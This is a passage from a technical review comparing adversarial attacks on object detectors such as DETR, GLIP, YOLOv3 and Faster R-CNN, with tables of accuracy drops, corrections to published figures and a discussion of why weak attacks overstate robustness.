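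The loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ treats $y'$ as the correct answer, so lowering it moves the surrogates' predictions towards that wrong answer. EBAD runs two nested loops. The inner loop performs PGD on the weighted sum. The outer loop queries the victim for its loss and adjusts the weights $\alpha_m$ to favour the most useful surrogates.

In the white-box test, the victim detector was its own only surrogate. With only one weight, the outer loop has nothing to adjust, so EBAD becomes little more than PGD towards a wrong label. The test covered seven detectors and 500 COCO images, with a limit of ten queries. YOLOv3 with MobileNet-V2, a small convolutional backbone, lost 43.4 percent of its AP50. RetinaNet lost 27.4 percent, YOLOv3 with Darknet-53 22.8, FCOS 18.3, Faster R-CNN 17.4, GLIP 14.9 and DETR 8.0. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that detectors with higher clean accuracy, such as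 DETR and GLIP, also tend to be relatively robust.

EBAD's aim makes that reading doubtful. According to Winter and colleagues, its designers measured success by the share of images in which a chosen object receives the chosen wrong label. A COCO photograph contains about seven objects, so an attack can fully succeed by that measure while leaving most detections intact. Nguyen and colleagues themselves caution that some of the attacks they tested do not aim to lower average precision.

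EBAD also uses its steps inefficiently. Nguyen and colleagues compared it on all 5,000 validation images with the untargeted version of TOG, which maximises the detector's whole training loss, much as plain PGD does. Both attacks had a budget of 10 and, in this comparison, full access to the victim. The table lists the remaining AP50.

| Detector (clean AP50) | Attack | One query | Ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
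| Faster R-CNN (58.1) | EBAD | 44.0 | 45.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (58.1) | TOG, untargeted | 48.3 | 25.8 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 (52.8) | EBAD | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 (52.8) | TOG, untargeted | 45.0 | 21.7 |

With nine more steps, TOG does far more damage and EBAD slightly less. Nguyen and colleagues found that EBAD's average change per pixel starts at the full 10 and shrinks to around 5 over later steps. They suspect that its optimisation, which comes from attacks on image classifiers, targets classification accuracy and only indirectly affects average precision. Whatever the cause, EBAD's perturbation after the extra steps is not the worst possible within its budget, since fewer steps did more damage.

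At ten queries, Faster R-CNN's loss was 22.4 percent under EBAD and 55.6 percent under TOG. This 33-point difference between attacks is more than three times the difference between Faster R-CNN and DETR under EBAD. Nguyen and colleagues did not test DETR or GLIP against TOG.

As expected, the other six detectors each lost the most to perturbations computed on themselves, but DETR lost slightly more to perturbations made on RetinaNet (8.8 percent) and on the MobileNet version of YOLOv3 (8.2 percent) than to those from its own gradients (8.0 percent). In a separate test on all 5,000 images, DETR lost 5.5 percent to random noise of size 10 and 25.5 percent to EBAD images computed on four convolutional detectors. An attacker who has DETR's weights could reuse the EBAD images, so 8.0 percent can't be near the limit of what white-box access allows.

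The small sample also adds some uncertainty. Under EBAD with a single surrogate, Faster R-CNN lost 17.4 percent on the 500 images but 22.4 percent on all 5,000. This difference is about twice the gap between Faster R-CNN and GLIP on the 500 images, so the order of neighbouring detectors is unreliable even as a ranking under this one attack.

One of the published TOG figures also needs correcting. For YOLOv3, Nguyen and colleagues print a drop of 60.22 percent next to scores of 52.8 and 21.7, but those scores give

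$$1-\frac{21.7}{52.8}=58.9\%$$

An attacked score of 21.0 would give a drop of about 60.2 percent, so one of the two printed numbers is probably a typo. Two other printed drops differ more from the values calculated from their scores. The printed drop is 14.77 percent instead of 22.5 for the fabrication version of TOG on Faster R-CNN, and 22.68 percent instead of 14.8 for the patch attack DPAttack on YOLOv3. These discrepancies don't affect the results for DETR or GLIP.

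With the corrected figure, TOG reduced performance by 58.9 percent on the one-stage YOLOv3 and 55.6 percent on the two-stage Faster R-CNN. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues cites an earlier finding from the DPAttack paper that two-stage detectors are harder to attack, and links this to their smaller receptive fields. These results are weak support for that finding, because the gap is only three points and the two detectors also differ in backbone.

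The limit of ten queries also weakens some attacks more than others. DPatch, another patch attack, removed only 6.4 percent of Faster R-CNN's accuracy in this test, but its original implementation ran for up to 200,000 iterations. Nguyen and colleagues chose the low limit because a real system might notice thousands of queries, which is a sensible concern when the attacker has to query someone else's detector. But an attacker who holds the weights can compute unlimited gradients on their own machine, so a test with this limit is a poor measure of the detector's robustness to white-box attacks.

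### AFOG and its learned map

AFOG, short for Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient, extends PGD with a map $A$ that assigns a weight to every pixel. At each step the attack multiplies this map into the perturbation $P$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x+A_k\odot P_k\big)$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\Pi$ limits the perturbation to the budget. Yahn and colleagues set the budget at 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 out of 255. The map starts at 1 everywhere, and the perturbation starts as random noise.

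"Attention" in the name refers to this map, which is part of the attack. AFOG does not single out the detector's own attention layers as Attention-Fool does, so it can also attack convolutional detectors. Its loss has a term for boxes and a term for classes:

$$L=\sum_{i}\big[f(x,o_i)-f(x_{\text{adv}},o_i^{\text{adv}})\big]+\sum_{i}\big[f(x,c_i)-f(x_{\text{adv}},c_i^{\text{adv}})\big]$$

Both sums run over the objects in the image. Where true labels are missing, the attack uses the detector's predictions on the clean image. The terms compare the detector's outputs for the box $o_i$ and class $c_i$ before and after the change, with the aim of lowering confidence in the original answers and raising it in wrong ones. The attack then updates both components:

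$$A_{k+1}=A_k+\alpha_A\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right),\qquad P_{k+1}=P_k+\alpha_P\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_k}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ normalises the gradient, and $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_P$ are step sizes. The paper's pseudocode has minus signs instead of plus signs, so the sign of the loss is ambiguous, but both versions are meant to make the detector's predictions worse.

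Ignoring the clipping, the chain rule gives $\partial L/\partial A=P\odot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If a pixel's current change would raise the loss, $P$ and $g$ have the same sign and the pixel's weight in the map rises; otherwise it falls. Plain PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it moves crucial and irrelevant pixels by the same amount at each step. With the map, AFOG can bring the crucial pixels to the perturbation limit sooner. In the examples Yahn and colleagues show, the map first concentrates on the main objects and then spreads to their surroundings, in one case to the sky above a boat.

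Two variants of AFOG change the attack's aim. AFOG-V, the vanishing variant, lowers the detector's loss against an empty list of objects, which pushes the detector to report no objects. AFOG-F, the fabrication variant, lowers the loss against a list that includes detections the detector would normally discard for low confidence, with the likelihood of each set to 1.

Yahn and colleagues ran all three attacks on 12 detectors, using 5,000 COCO images and ten steps. The table gives mAP, with the relative drop under AFOG in the final column. An asterisk marks models that combine the named backbone with DINO's head.

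| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F | Drop, AFOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 90% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 76.0 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 88% |
| Deformable DETR | 40.0 | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 89% |
| ResNet-50* | 47.6 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 89% |
| AlignDETR | 47.6 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 65% |
| ViTDet* | 108.1 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 93% |
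| ConvNeXt* | 219.0 | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 93% |
| Swin-L* | 217.2 | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 87% |
| InternImage* | 241.0 | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 87% |
| FocalNet* | 228.9 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 88% |
| EVA* | 1,037.2 | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 80% |
| DETA | 218.8 | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 59% |

Yahn and colleagues call all 12 models detection transformers. The term fits their heads, but the ResNet, ConvNeXt and InternImage backbones are convolutional. The ConvNeXt and Swin-L detectors can be compared closely because they use the same head and have nearly the same size and clean score. The Swin-L detector kept slightly more accuracy under all three attacks. But the InternImage detector matched it at 7.3 under AFOG, so the small advantage doesn't seem to come from using attention instead of convolution.

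AlignDETR, which changes DETR's classification loss, and DETA, a relative of DETR that brings back NMS, appear to be exceptions under AFOG itself but not under its fabrication and vanishing variants. AlignDETR kept 18.1 mAP under AFOG, more than three times as much as the ResNet-50 model of the same size. It fell to 1.4 under the fabrication variant and 1.6 under the vanishing variant, so its resistance was specific to the loss that AFOG uses. DETA fell to about 4 under both variants. Every detector in the table scored 5.2 or less under at least one of the three attacks.

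The most effective goal for an attack evidently depends on the detector. In Nguyen and colleagues' TOG tests, the untargeted version did the most damage at ten queries, whereas here the vanishing version did more damage than the generic attack on 11 of the 12 detectors. A fair measurement would involve running several attacks on each detector and keeping its lowest score.

Yahn and colleagues summarise their results as 2.5-fold to 37.8-fold reductions in score. The smaller figure is for DETA under AFOG and the larger is for AlignDETR under AFOG-F, so the range mixes different attacks. AFOG itself reduced scores by 2.5-fold to about 14-fold. In their table, ViTDet fell from 54.9 to 0.9 under AFOG-V, a reduction of about 61-fold, which is larger than the stated maximum.

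The learned map contributes much less to these results than the gradient does. Removing it made AFOG 15.1 percent less effective on average and 30.6 percent less effective on InternImage, the largest drop. If those are relative differences in mAP under attack, InternImage's mAP would still have fallen to about 10 without the map. In that case, nearly all of the damage comes from ordinary gradient steps on a suitable loss, and the attacker doesn't need special knowledge of transformers.

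Yahn and colleagues also examined cases in which AFOG failed, usually because the picture's main subject remained detectable. They compared attention maps from DETR's last encoder layer. Before the attack, a point on an elephant attended to the rest of the animal, but by the eighth step this link had disappeared. In two failed attacks, the corresponding links remained. They call the disruption catastrophic forgetting, a term for a network losing earlier learning when it is trained further, but the attack doesn't change the detector's weights, only its response to the altered image. As with the maps from Nazeri and colleagues, a few examples can't show whether the attention failed first.

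#### Convolutional detectors under the same attack

For convolutional detectors, Yahn and colleagues switched from COCO to PASCAL VOC. AFOG reduced YOLOv3's score from 83.4 to 2.3, SSD's from 76.1 to 0.5 and Faster R-CNN's from 67.4 to 2.4. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 2.62 for YOLOv3 and 2.07 for Faster R-CNN.) The published scores for TOG on the same three detectors were 0.6, 0.9 and 2.6, so AFOG was weaker on YOLOv3 and slightly stronger on the other two.

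These are losses of 96 to 99 percent, against 90 percent for DETR with ResNet-50, and every detector was close to useless by the end of the attack. The difference may not reflect a small advantage for DETR, because the two sets of results come from different images, with 20 classes in one set and 80 in the other, and VOC scores usually use the single overlap threshold of 0.5.

AFOG's lead over earlier attacks on transformers is harder to judge. Yahn and colleagues compare it with 11 published attacks, most of which computed their perturbations on surrogate models and so had less access to the detector under attack. Another, Attention-Fool, changes only a small patch. EBAD is listed with a DETR score of 34.9, which would be a loss of 17 percent, about twice the white-box drop that Nguyen and colleagues report. The older GARSDC also defeated DETR, lowering its score to 6.0, although it needed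 more than 3,000 iterations and a budget of about 13.

### Standard gradient attacks as a check

If DETR resisted white-box attacks in general, and AFOG had only found an unusual weakness, DETR should keep much of its accuracy under the standard methods. Nazeri and colleagues tested three of them on four DETR versions. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step along the sign of the gradient. PGD here took ten steps and could change each colour value by at most 10 out of 255, the same limits as EBAD. In C&W, a larger constant $c$ gives more weight to fooling the detector and less to keeping the change small. All three attacked only DETR's class predictions.

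The ranges in the table cover ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, each with and without dilation. Scores are mAP, and the number after FGSM or PGD is the step size on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 to 44.9 | 35.2 to 38.3 |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 32.7 to 35.4 | 20.9 to 32.4 |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 29.3 to 32.2 | 16.2 to 17.7 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 18.8 to 20.5 | 7.9 to 9.7 |
| PGD, 0.03 | 8.6 to 9.5 | 3.6 to 4.8 |
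| PGD, 0.1 | 6.0 to 7.3 | 2.3 to 3.4 |
| C&W, $c=1$ | 11.1 to 13.7 | 5.6 to 7.1 |
| C&W, $c=3$ | 9.9 to 11.2 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| C&W, $c=5$ | 8.1 to 8.8 | 3.4 to 4.9 |

PGD with the smaller step reduced the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 on COCO from 42.0 to 9.5, a loss of 77 percent. With the same number of steps and the same budget, EBAD reduced the AP50 of the same type of detector by 8.0 percent. The measures and images differ, but the main difference is that PGD pushed every prediction away from the ground truth. Even the weakest attack in the table, a single FGSM step of about 8 out of 255, reduced this detector's mAP by 22 percent.

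The four versions stayed within 1.3 points of one another under PGD on COCO. But under the Attention-Fool patch, the undilated ResNet-50 version kept 21.0 mAP and the ResNet-101 version only 2.1. That gap can't reflect a general difference in robustness between the two backbones, because it disappears when the attack covers the whole image.

Scores fell even lower on KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, than on COCO. A single large FGSM step left all four versions below 10, and PGD left them below 5. Nazeri and colleagues retrained the detectors on KITTI for only 25 epochs and tested them on 1,871 images, so the training may explain part of the difference. The results therefore do not show that road scenes are inherently easier to attack.

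Li and colleagues provide the missing comparison with convolutional designs. They ran three versions of their 20-step PGD attack on detectors with ordinary training. The first maximised the classification loss, the second maximised the box loss, and the third combined the two and weighted each object according to how many objects of its class were in the image. The table gives AP50.

| Detector | Dataset, budget | Clean | Class loss | Box loss | Both, weighted |
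|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | VOC, 8 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC, 8 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO, 4 | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FCOS | COCO, 4 | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR | COCO, 4 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

The three COCO rows come close to a controlled comparison of detection heads. All three detectors use ResNet-50 and were tested with the same attack, at half of AFOG's budget. Their clean scores are within 1.3 points of each other. The transformer head made no useful difference, as DN-DETR fell to 0.2 under the attack on the class loss, between Faster R-CNN and FCOS.

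When the attack targeted only the bounding boxes, DN-DETR kept 6.4 AP50 and Faster R-CNN kept 0.1. The location predictions from DN-DETR's head may be somewhat harder to disrupt. This would protect it only from an attacker who ignored the class scores, and an attacker with white-box access has no reason to ignore them.

### Upper bounds on robustness

A detector's robust accuracy at a given budget is its accuracy on the worst images an attacker could make within that budget. In symbols, with $\text{acc}$ for accuracy on the test set,

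$$R_\epsilon=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{acc}(x+\delta)\ \le\ \text{acc}(x+\delta_{\text{attack}})$$

where the attacker may choose a different $\delta$ for each image. An actual attack finds some perturbation, which may or may not be the worst one. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the detector may be much weaker than the measurement suggests. EBAD established only that DETR's robust AP50 at a budget of 10 is at most about 92 percent of its clean value. PGD then showed that DETR could keep no more than about 23 percent of its mAP at the same budget. The two results are consistent, and the lower bound tells us more.

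The tests by Nguyen and colleagues and by Yahn and colleagues only appear to contradict each other. The EBAD test measured how well DETR withstands that particular attack. It would be evidence that DETR is robust only if EBAD came close to finding the worst perturbation, and the results with TOG, PGD and AFOG suggest that it does not.

For the same reason, the ranking of two detectors under one strong attack might reverse under a better one. AlignDETR scored 18.1 under AFOG and the ResNet-50 model with DINO's head scored 5.3, but their lowest scores over the three attacks were 1.4 and 1.5.

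Scores close to zero are an exception, because accuracy can't fall below zero and the upper bound must then be close to the true value. Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR therefore have almost no robust accuracy at a budget of 4 after ordinary training. FCOS kept 1.4 and DN-DETR kept 0.2, but this doesn't show that FCOS is seven times as robust. Any real difference between these heads would have to appear at smaller budgets, where a strong attack still leaves scores far enough apart to compare.

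How GLIP compares is less certain. EBAD's 14.9 percent is a weak bound for it, as 8.0 percent was for DETR. The Swin-L detector collapsed under AFOG, so a Swin backbone gives little protection by itself, but that detector has a different head from GLIP's and no text input. A direct attack on GLIP with a loss suited to it would be much better evidence.

### The same attack with other weights or another image size

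The same attack can also lower a detector's score by very different amounts in different tests, so a low score is not a fixed property of the attack. Yahn and colleagues quote results from TOG's designers in which the attack cut YOLOv3's score on PASCAL VOC from 83.4 to 0.6, a loss of 99 percent. Nguyen and colleagues gave TOG a slightly larger budget, but it removed only 58.9 percent of YOLOv3's AP50 on COCO.

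The datasets may explain part of this gap, but the weights and the code differed too. Nguyen and colleagues took their weights from MMDetection, an open-source collection of detectors, and rewrote TOG to work with it. They warn that their results may differ from the originals because they worked from the published description. They add that software frameworks supply different weights for the same architecture and sometimes update them, so even scores on clean images vary. The name "YOLOv3" is therefore too imprecise for one study's result to carry over to another.

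Image size could also matter, because resizing blends neighbouring pixels. If an attack raises one pixel by 8 and lowers the next by 8, their average is unchanged, so shrinking the image could largely cancel a perturbation that alternates in this way from pixel to pixel.

Detectors commonly resize their input, so an attacker who computes the perturbation at the detector's internal resolution and then saves the image at another size may lose some of the effect before the image reaches the network. AFOG's algorithm passes the altered image straight to the detector, so its 4.1 mAP applies to an attacker who controls the exact pixels that DETR processes. Someone who can only upload a file or place an object in front of a camera has less control.

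Resizing would be a poor defence, however, against an attacker who expects it. Common resizing methods are differentiable, so the attacker can include the operation when computing the gradient. If the final size is unknown, the attacker can use Expectation Over Transformation, a method that Nguyen and colleagues describe for physical attacks. It averages the attack's loss over many random changes to the picture, such as different lighting and viewing angles, and looks for a perturbation that works across them:

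$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,L_{\text{adv}}\big(t(x+\delta),y;\Theta\big)$$

Here $t$ is one change drawn from a set $T$, which could include resizing to several resolutions.

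## Attacks made on one detector and tried on another

The newest detectors look much better under transfer attacks than in white-box tests. Most of the figures come from two comparisons. Winter and colleagues ran four attacks, some very strong, on seven detectors, and Nguyen and colleagues ran one weaker attack on 23. Both groups made their perturbations mostly on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, so a newer detector that lost little accuracy may be robust, or may simply have little in common with those two.

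### CAA and OSFD

Winter and colleagues took detectors trained on COCO and tested them on PASCAL VOC images, whose classes COCO also covers. They used four attacks. EBAD changes labels, Phantom Sponges adds phantom boxes, and CAA and OSFD come from papers on transfer between detectors.

CAA exploits the fact that a detector's answer for one object depends partly on the rest of the scene. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021), the attacker first compiles a graph from ordinary photographs. It records how often each class appears alongside each other class, and at what distance and relative size. Suppose the attacker wants a detector to call a bird a table. In the paper's example, the graph links tables to chairs with a probability of 0.46, so the attacker also tries to turn a second bird into a chair, and may add a phantom chair beside the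 table. Cai and colleagues call these extra targets helper objects. The attack then lowers the surrogates' training loss on the false list of objects $O'$:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}(\text{clip}(x+\delta);O')\big)$$

In the original version of CAA, the attacker adds one helper at a time, tries each image on the victim detector, and stops when the detector gives the wrong label or after six attempts. Winter and colleagues ran CAA without a victim detector to query.

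Because $\epsilon$ limits only each step, the final images changed by far more than $\epsilon$. Winter and colleagues measured an average maximum change of 44 per pixel with $\epsilon=10$ and 56 with $\epsilon=30$. The larger changes made the attack much stronger. Faster R-CNN, one of the surrogates, lost 89.0 percent of its AP50 to their $\epsilon=10$ version. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the attack on COCO under the name CAT, with a strict limit of 10, Faster R-CNN lost 16.7 percent.

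*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents OSFD, an attack that weakens the backbone features belonging to objects and strengthens those around the objects' boundaries, so that other detectors confuse objects with background. The attack also uses data augmentation. Because its loss applies to features that the head has not yet processed, the perturbation should depend less on how the surrogate turns features into boxes.

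### Seven detectors under four attacks

Below the clean scores, the table gives relative drops in AP50, in percent. An asterisk marks a white-box result, where the attack used that detector's own gradients. CAA and EBAD both used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. The name after EBAD is the detector it queried to adjust the surrogates' weights, and the name after OSFD is its only surrogate.

| Attack | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | FCOS, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | DETR, ResNet-50 | Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | YOLOX, CSPNet | DINO, Swin-L |
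|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean AP50) | 75.8 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| CAA, 10 | 83.8* | 17.7 | 89.0* | 23.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| CAA, 30 | 92.1* | 41.2 | 95.7* | 54.7 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| EBAD, 30 (YOLOv3) | 74.5* | 39.0 | 72.5* | 53.9 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| EBAD, 30 (Faster R-CNN) | 69.3* | 36.0 | 67.1* | 47.4 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| OSFD (YOLOv3) | 91.3* | 92.6 | 90.7 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 27.3 |
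| OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | 70.4 | 96.7 | 95.7* | 93.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 15.4 |
| OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | 67.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 99.4* | 76.1 | 40.2 |
| Phantom Sponges | 16.0* | 18.8 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 2.3 |

Images attacked with OSFD on YOLOv3 cut every detector's accuracy by at least 84 percent, except DINO's, which fell by 27.3 percent. DINO still scored about 65 AP50 on those images, while DETR scored about 8. CAA and EBAD cut DINO's accuracy by less than 5 percent, even though both attacks left visible artefacts at $\epsilon=30$, with LPIPS scores above 0.3.

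Only DINO resisted OSFD in Winter and colleagues' table, so their conclusion that the attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors rests on a single detector. DETR, which has a transformer head, lost about 90 percent to every version of OSFD. Mask R-CNN, tested here with a transformer backbone, lost 85.5 and 77.6 percent to perturbations computed on convolutional backbones.

OSFD images made on YOLOv3 reduced DETR's average precision, with all classes merged, by 93.9 percent, but DETR still found and correctly labelled about 31 percent of the true objects, down from 92 percent. The second measure excludes false detections, so many of DETR's remaining correct boxes must have appeared among confident wrong ones. DINO's merged-class average precision fell by 29.9 percent, and its share of true objects found and correctly labelled fell by 12.4 percent.

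This breakdown can't be used for Mask R-CNN, because Winter and colleagues print identical rows for it and FCOS. The shared row probably belongs to FCOS, because its merged score on clean images (81.6) is slightly above FCOS's ordinary AP50 (78.9) but below Mask R-CNN's (86.9). Every other detector's merged score is slightly above its ordinary AP50.

### Head and backbone

The five detectors that were not surrogates for CAA differ more clearly under that attack at $\epsilon=30$ than under OSFD. DETR lost 54.7 percent and FCOS lost 41.2 percent, and both have the same ResNet-50 backbone as the surrogate Faster R-CNN. DETR's transformer head gave it no advantage over FCOS. Mask R-CNN, which has nearly the same head as Faster R-CNN but a Swin backbone, lost only 15.8 percent. The five detectors ranked in the same order under EBAD.

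In these figures, a victim's backbone predicts its loss much better than its head does. But a detector can have a small loss without a transformer backbone. YOLOX is fully convolutional and lost 10.6 percent, less than the Swin Mask R-CNN.

OSFD removed most of this advantage, since Mask R-CNN and YOLOX lost about 85 percent when YOLOv3 was the surrogate. Whatever protected them from CAA was therefore specific to attacks of that kind. DINO's result is harder to explain because it differs from DETR in its backbone and training, and from Mask R-CNN in its head and backbone size. Winter and colleagues tested neither a Swin-L backbone with another head nor DINO's head on a ResNet, so their results don't show whether the backbone or the head was responsible.

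### Forty-nine pairs of surrogate and victim

Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to test every pairing of seven detectors on 500 COCO images, with a strict perturbation limit of 10. The table gives the drop in AP50 for six victims and omits white-box cases. GLIP appears only as a surrogate. The noise column comes from a separate run on all 5,000 validation images, using random noise of the same maximum size.

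| Victim | From Faster R-CNN | From YOLOv3, Darknet | From YOLOv3, MobileNet | From RetinaNet | From FCOS | From DETR | From GLIP | Mean | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | – | 10.2 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 6.0 | – | 6.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 3.8 | 7.6 | – | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
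| RetinaNet | 19.1 | 10.3 | 7.1 | – | 10.5 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| FCOS | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.7 | – | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| DETR | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 7.2 | – | 7.5 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

These attacks barely work. The mean drop is between 1.4 and 1.9 times the drop from random noise, and for DETR the two drops differ by just over two points. Rankings based on such small effects reflect each detector's tolerance of noise more than its resistance to an attacker.

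Attacks sometimes transfer better between detectors that share a component. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, FCOS and DETR all have a ResNet-50 backbone. RetinaNet lost 13.6 percent on average to attacks made on the other three and 8.6 percent to attacks made on detectors with different backbones. The averages were 11.0 and 8.9 percent for Faster R-CNN, 7.1 and 6.2 for FCOS, and 7.8 and 7.9 for DETR, so DETR was no more vulnerable to attacks made on detectors with its own kind of backbone. Sharing a head seems to matter for YOLOv3 with MobileNet, which lost 7.6 percent to attacks made on the other YOLOv3 and at most 4.6 percent to attacks made on any other detector.

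YOLOv3 with MobileNet had the smallest mean drop in the transfer test, 4.4 percent, but the largest white-box drop of all seven detectors, 43.4 percent. The transfer results alone would therefore make the detector most vulnerable to EBAD look like the most robust. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attacks and robustness to transfer attacks are not correlated.

### Stronger ensembles and unseen detectors

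In a larger test, Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to make three sets of images from all 5,000 validation images, then ran them through many detectors. The first set used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, the second added FCOS and SSD, and the third used YOLOv3 and a GLIP with a Swin-T backbone. For all three sets, EBAD queried RetinaNet for its loss.

Nguyen and colleagues refer to 26 unseen detectors, but their table lists 23, including some of the surrogates. The rows below cover DETR and the convolutional detectors. An asterisk marks a detector that EBAD used as a surrogate or queried for that set. The size columns are for the four-surrogate set and use mAP, which is stricter than the AP50 used in the other columns. All figures are relative drops in percent.

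| Detector | Noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates | Small objects | Medium | Large | YOLOv3 and GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 5.9 | 27.7* | 35.6* | 41.0 | 34.9 | 33.1 | 13.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 25.9 | 20.9 | 12.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 5.3 | 14.5 | 22.7 | 31.3 | 24.8 | 21.5 | 12.1 |
| Libra R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 33.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
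| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 2.8 | 21.6* | 25.4* | 23.6 | 22.2 | 28.4 | 16.1* |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet-V2 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 5.8 | 23.3* | 32.0* | 38.2 | 32.8 | 33.9 | 14.6* |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 23.1 | 35.0 | 24.8 | 21.6 | 12.5 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 26.8* | 30.6 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 9.8 |
| FCOS, ResNet-101 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 11.5 |
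| FCOS, ResNeXt-101 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 20.3 | 29.2 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 12.5 |
| RTMDet, tiny | 3.8 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 7.3 |
| RTMDet, medium | 4.1 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.9 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| RTMDet, large | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 11.6 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| RTMDet, extra large | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

DETR lost 25.5 percent on the images made with four surrogates, in the middle of the range for the older convolutional detectors. Among two-stage detectors, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 lost 23.3 percent and Libra R-CNN lost 27.6 percent. RTMDet lost only 10 to 12 percent, though it has no attention-based head and wasn't trained on extra detection data. A transformer head alone therefore can't explain the small drops of modern detectors, since DETR has one and lost about as much as the older detectors.

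Nguyen and colleagues suggest that new architectures and larger training sets may make recent detectors more robust. But the older YOLOv3 with MobileNet lost 9.5 percent, slightly less than any RTMDet. The tiny and medium RTMDets lost more than 10 percent in the four-surrogate test, although the paper states that RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO all stayed below that figure. Model size made little difference within the RTMDet family, where the extra-large version lost only 2.5 points less than the tiny one. This gives little reason to think that size alone protected DINO in the other benchmark.

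Adding FCOS and SSD to EBAD's surrogates increased the damage to every detector. DETR's loss rose by nearly nine points and the large RTMDet's by 2.5. EBAD did less damage to DETR and all four RTMDets with YOLOv3 and GLIP as surrogates than with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, so a newer surrogate doesn't necessarily make an attack more effective against newer detectors.

#### Small objects

In nearly every case, detectors lost the largest share of their mAP on small objects, those covering fewer than 32 by 32 pixels. Under the four-surrogate attack, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 lost 33.0 percent of its mAP on small objects and 20.9 percent on large ones. The surrogate YOLOv3 instead lost the most on large objects.

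Nguyen and colleagues describe the gap as smaller for newer detectors. This is true of DETR, whose gap is about six points, but the large RTMDet has a gap of 15 points, wider than any older detector's in the table. Small objects also have much lower clean scores, so the same loss in points is a larger relative drop. Small objects may also be more sensitive to any disturbance, adversarial or not, and the noise results cannot be used to check this because they are not divided by object size.

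### Similarity to the surrogate

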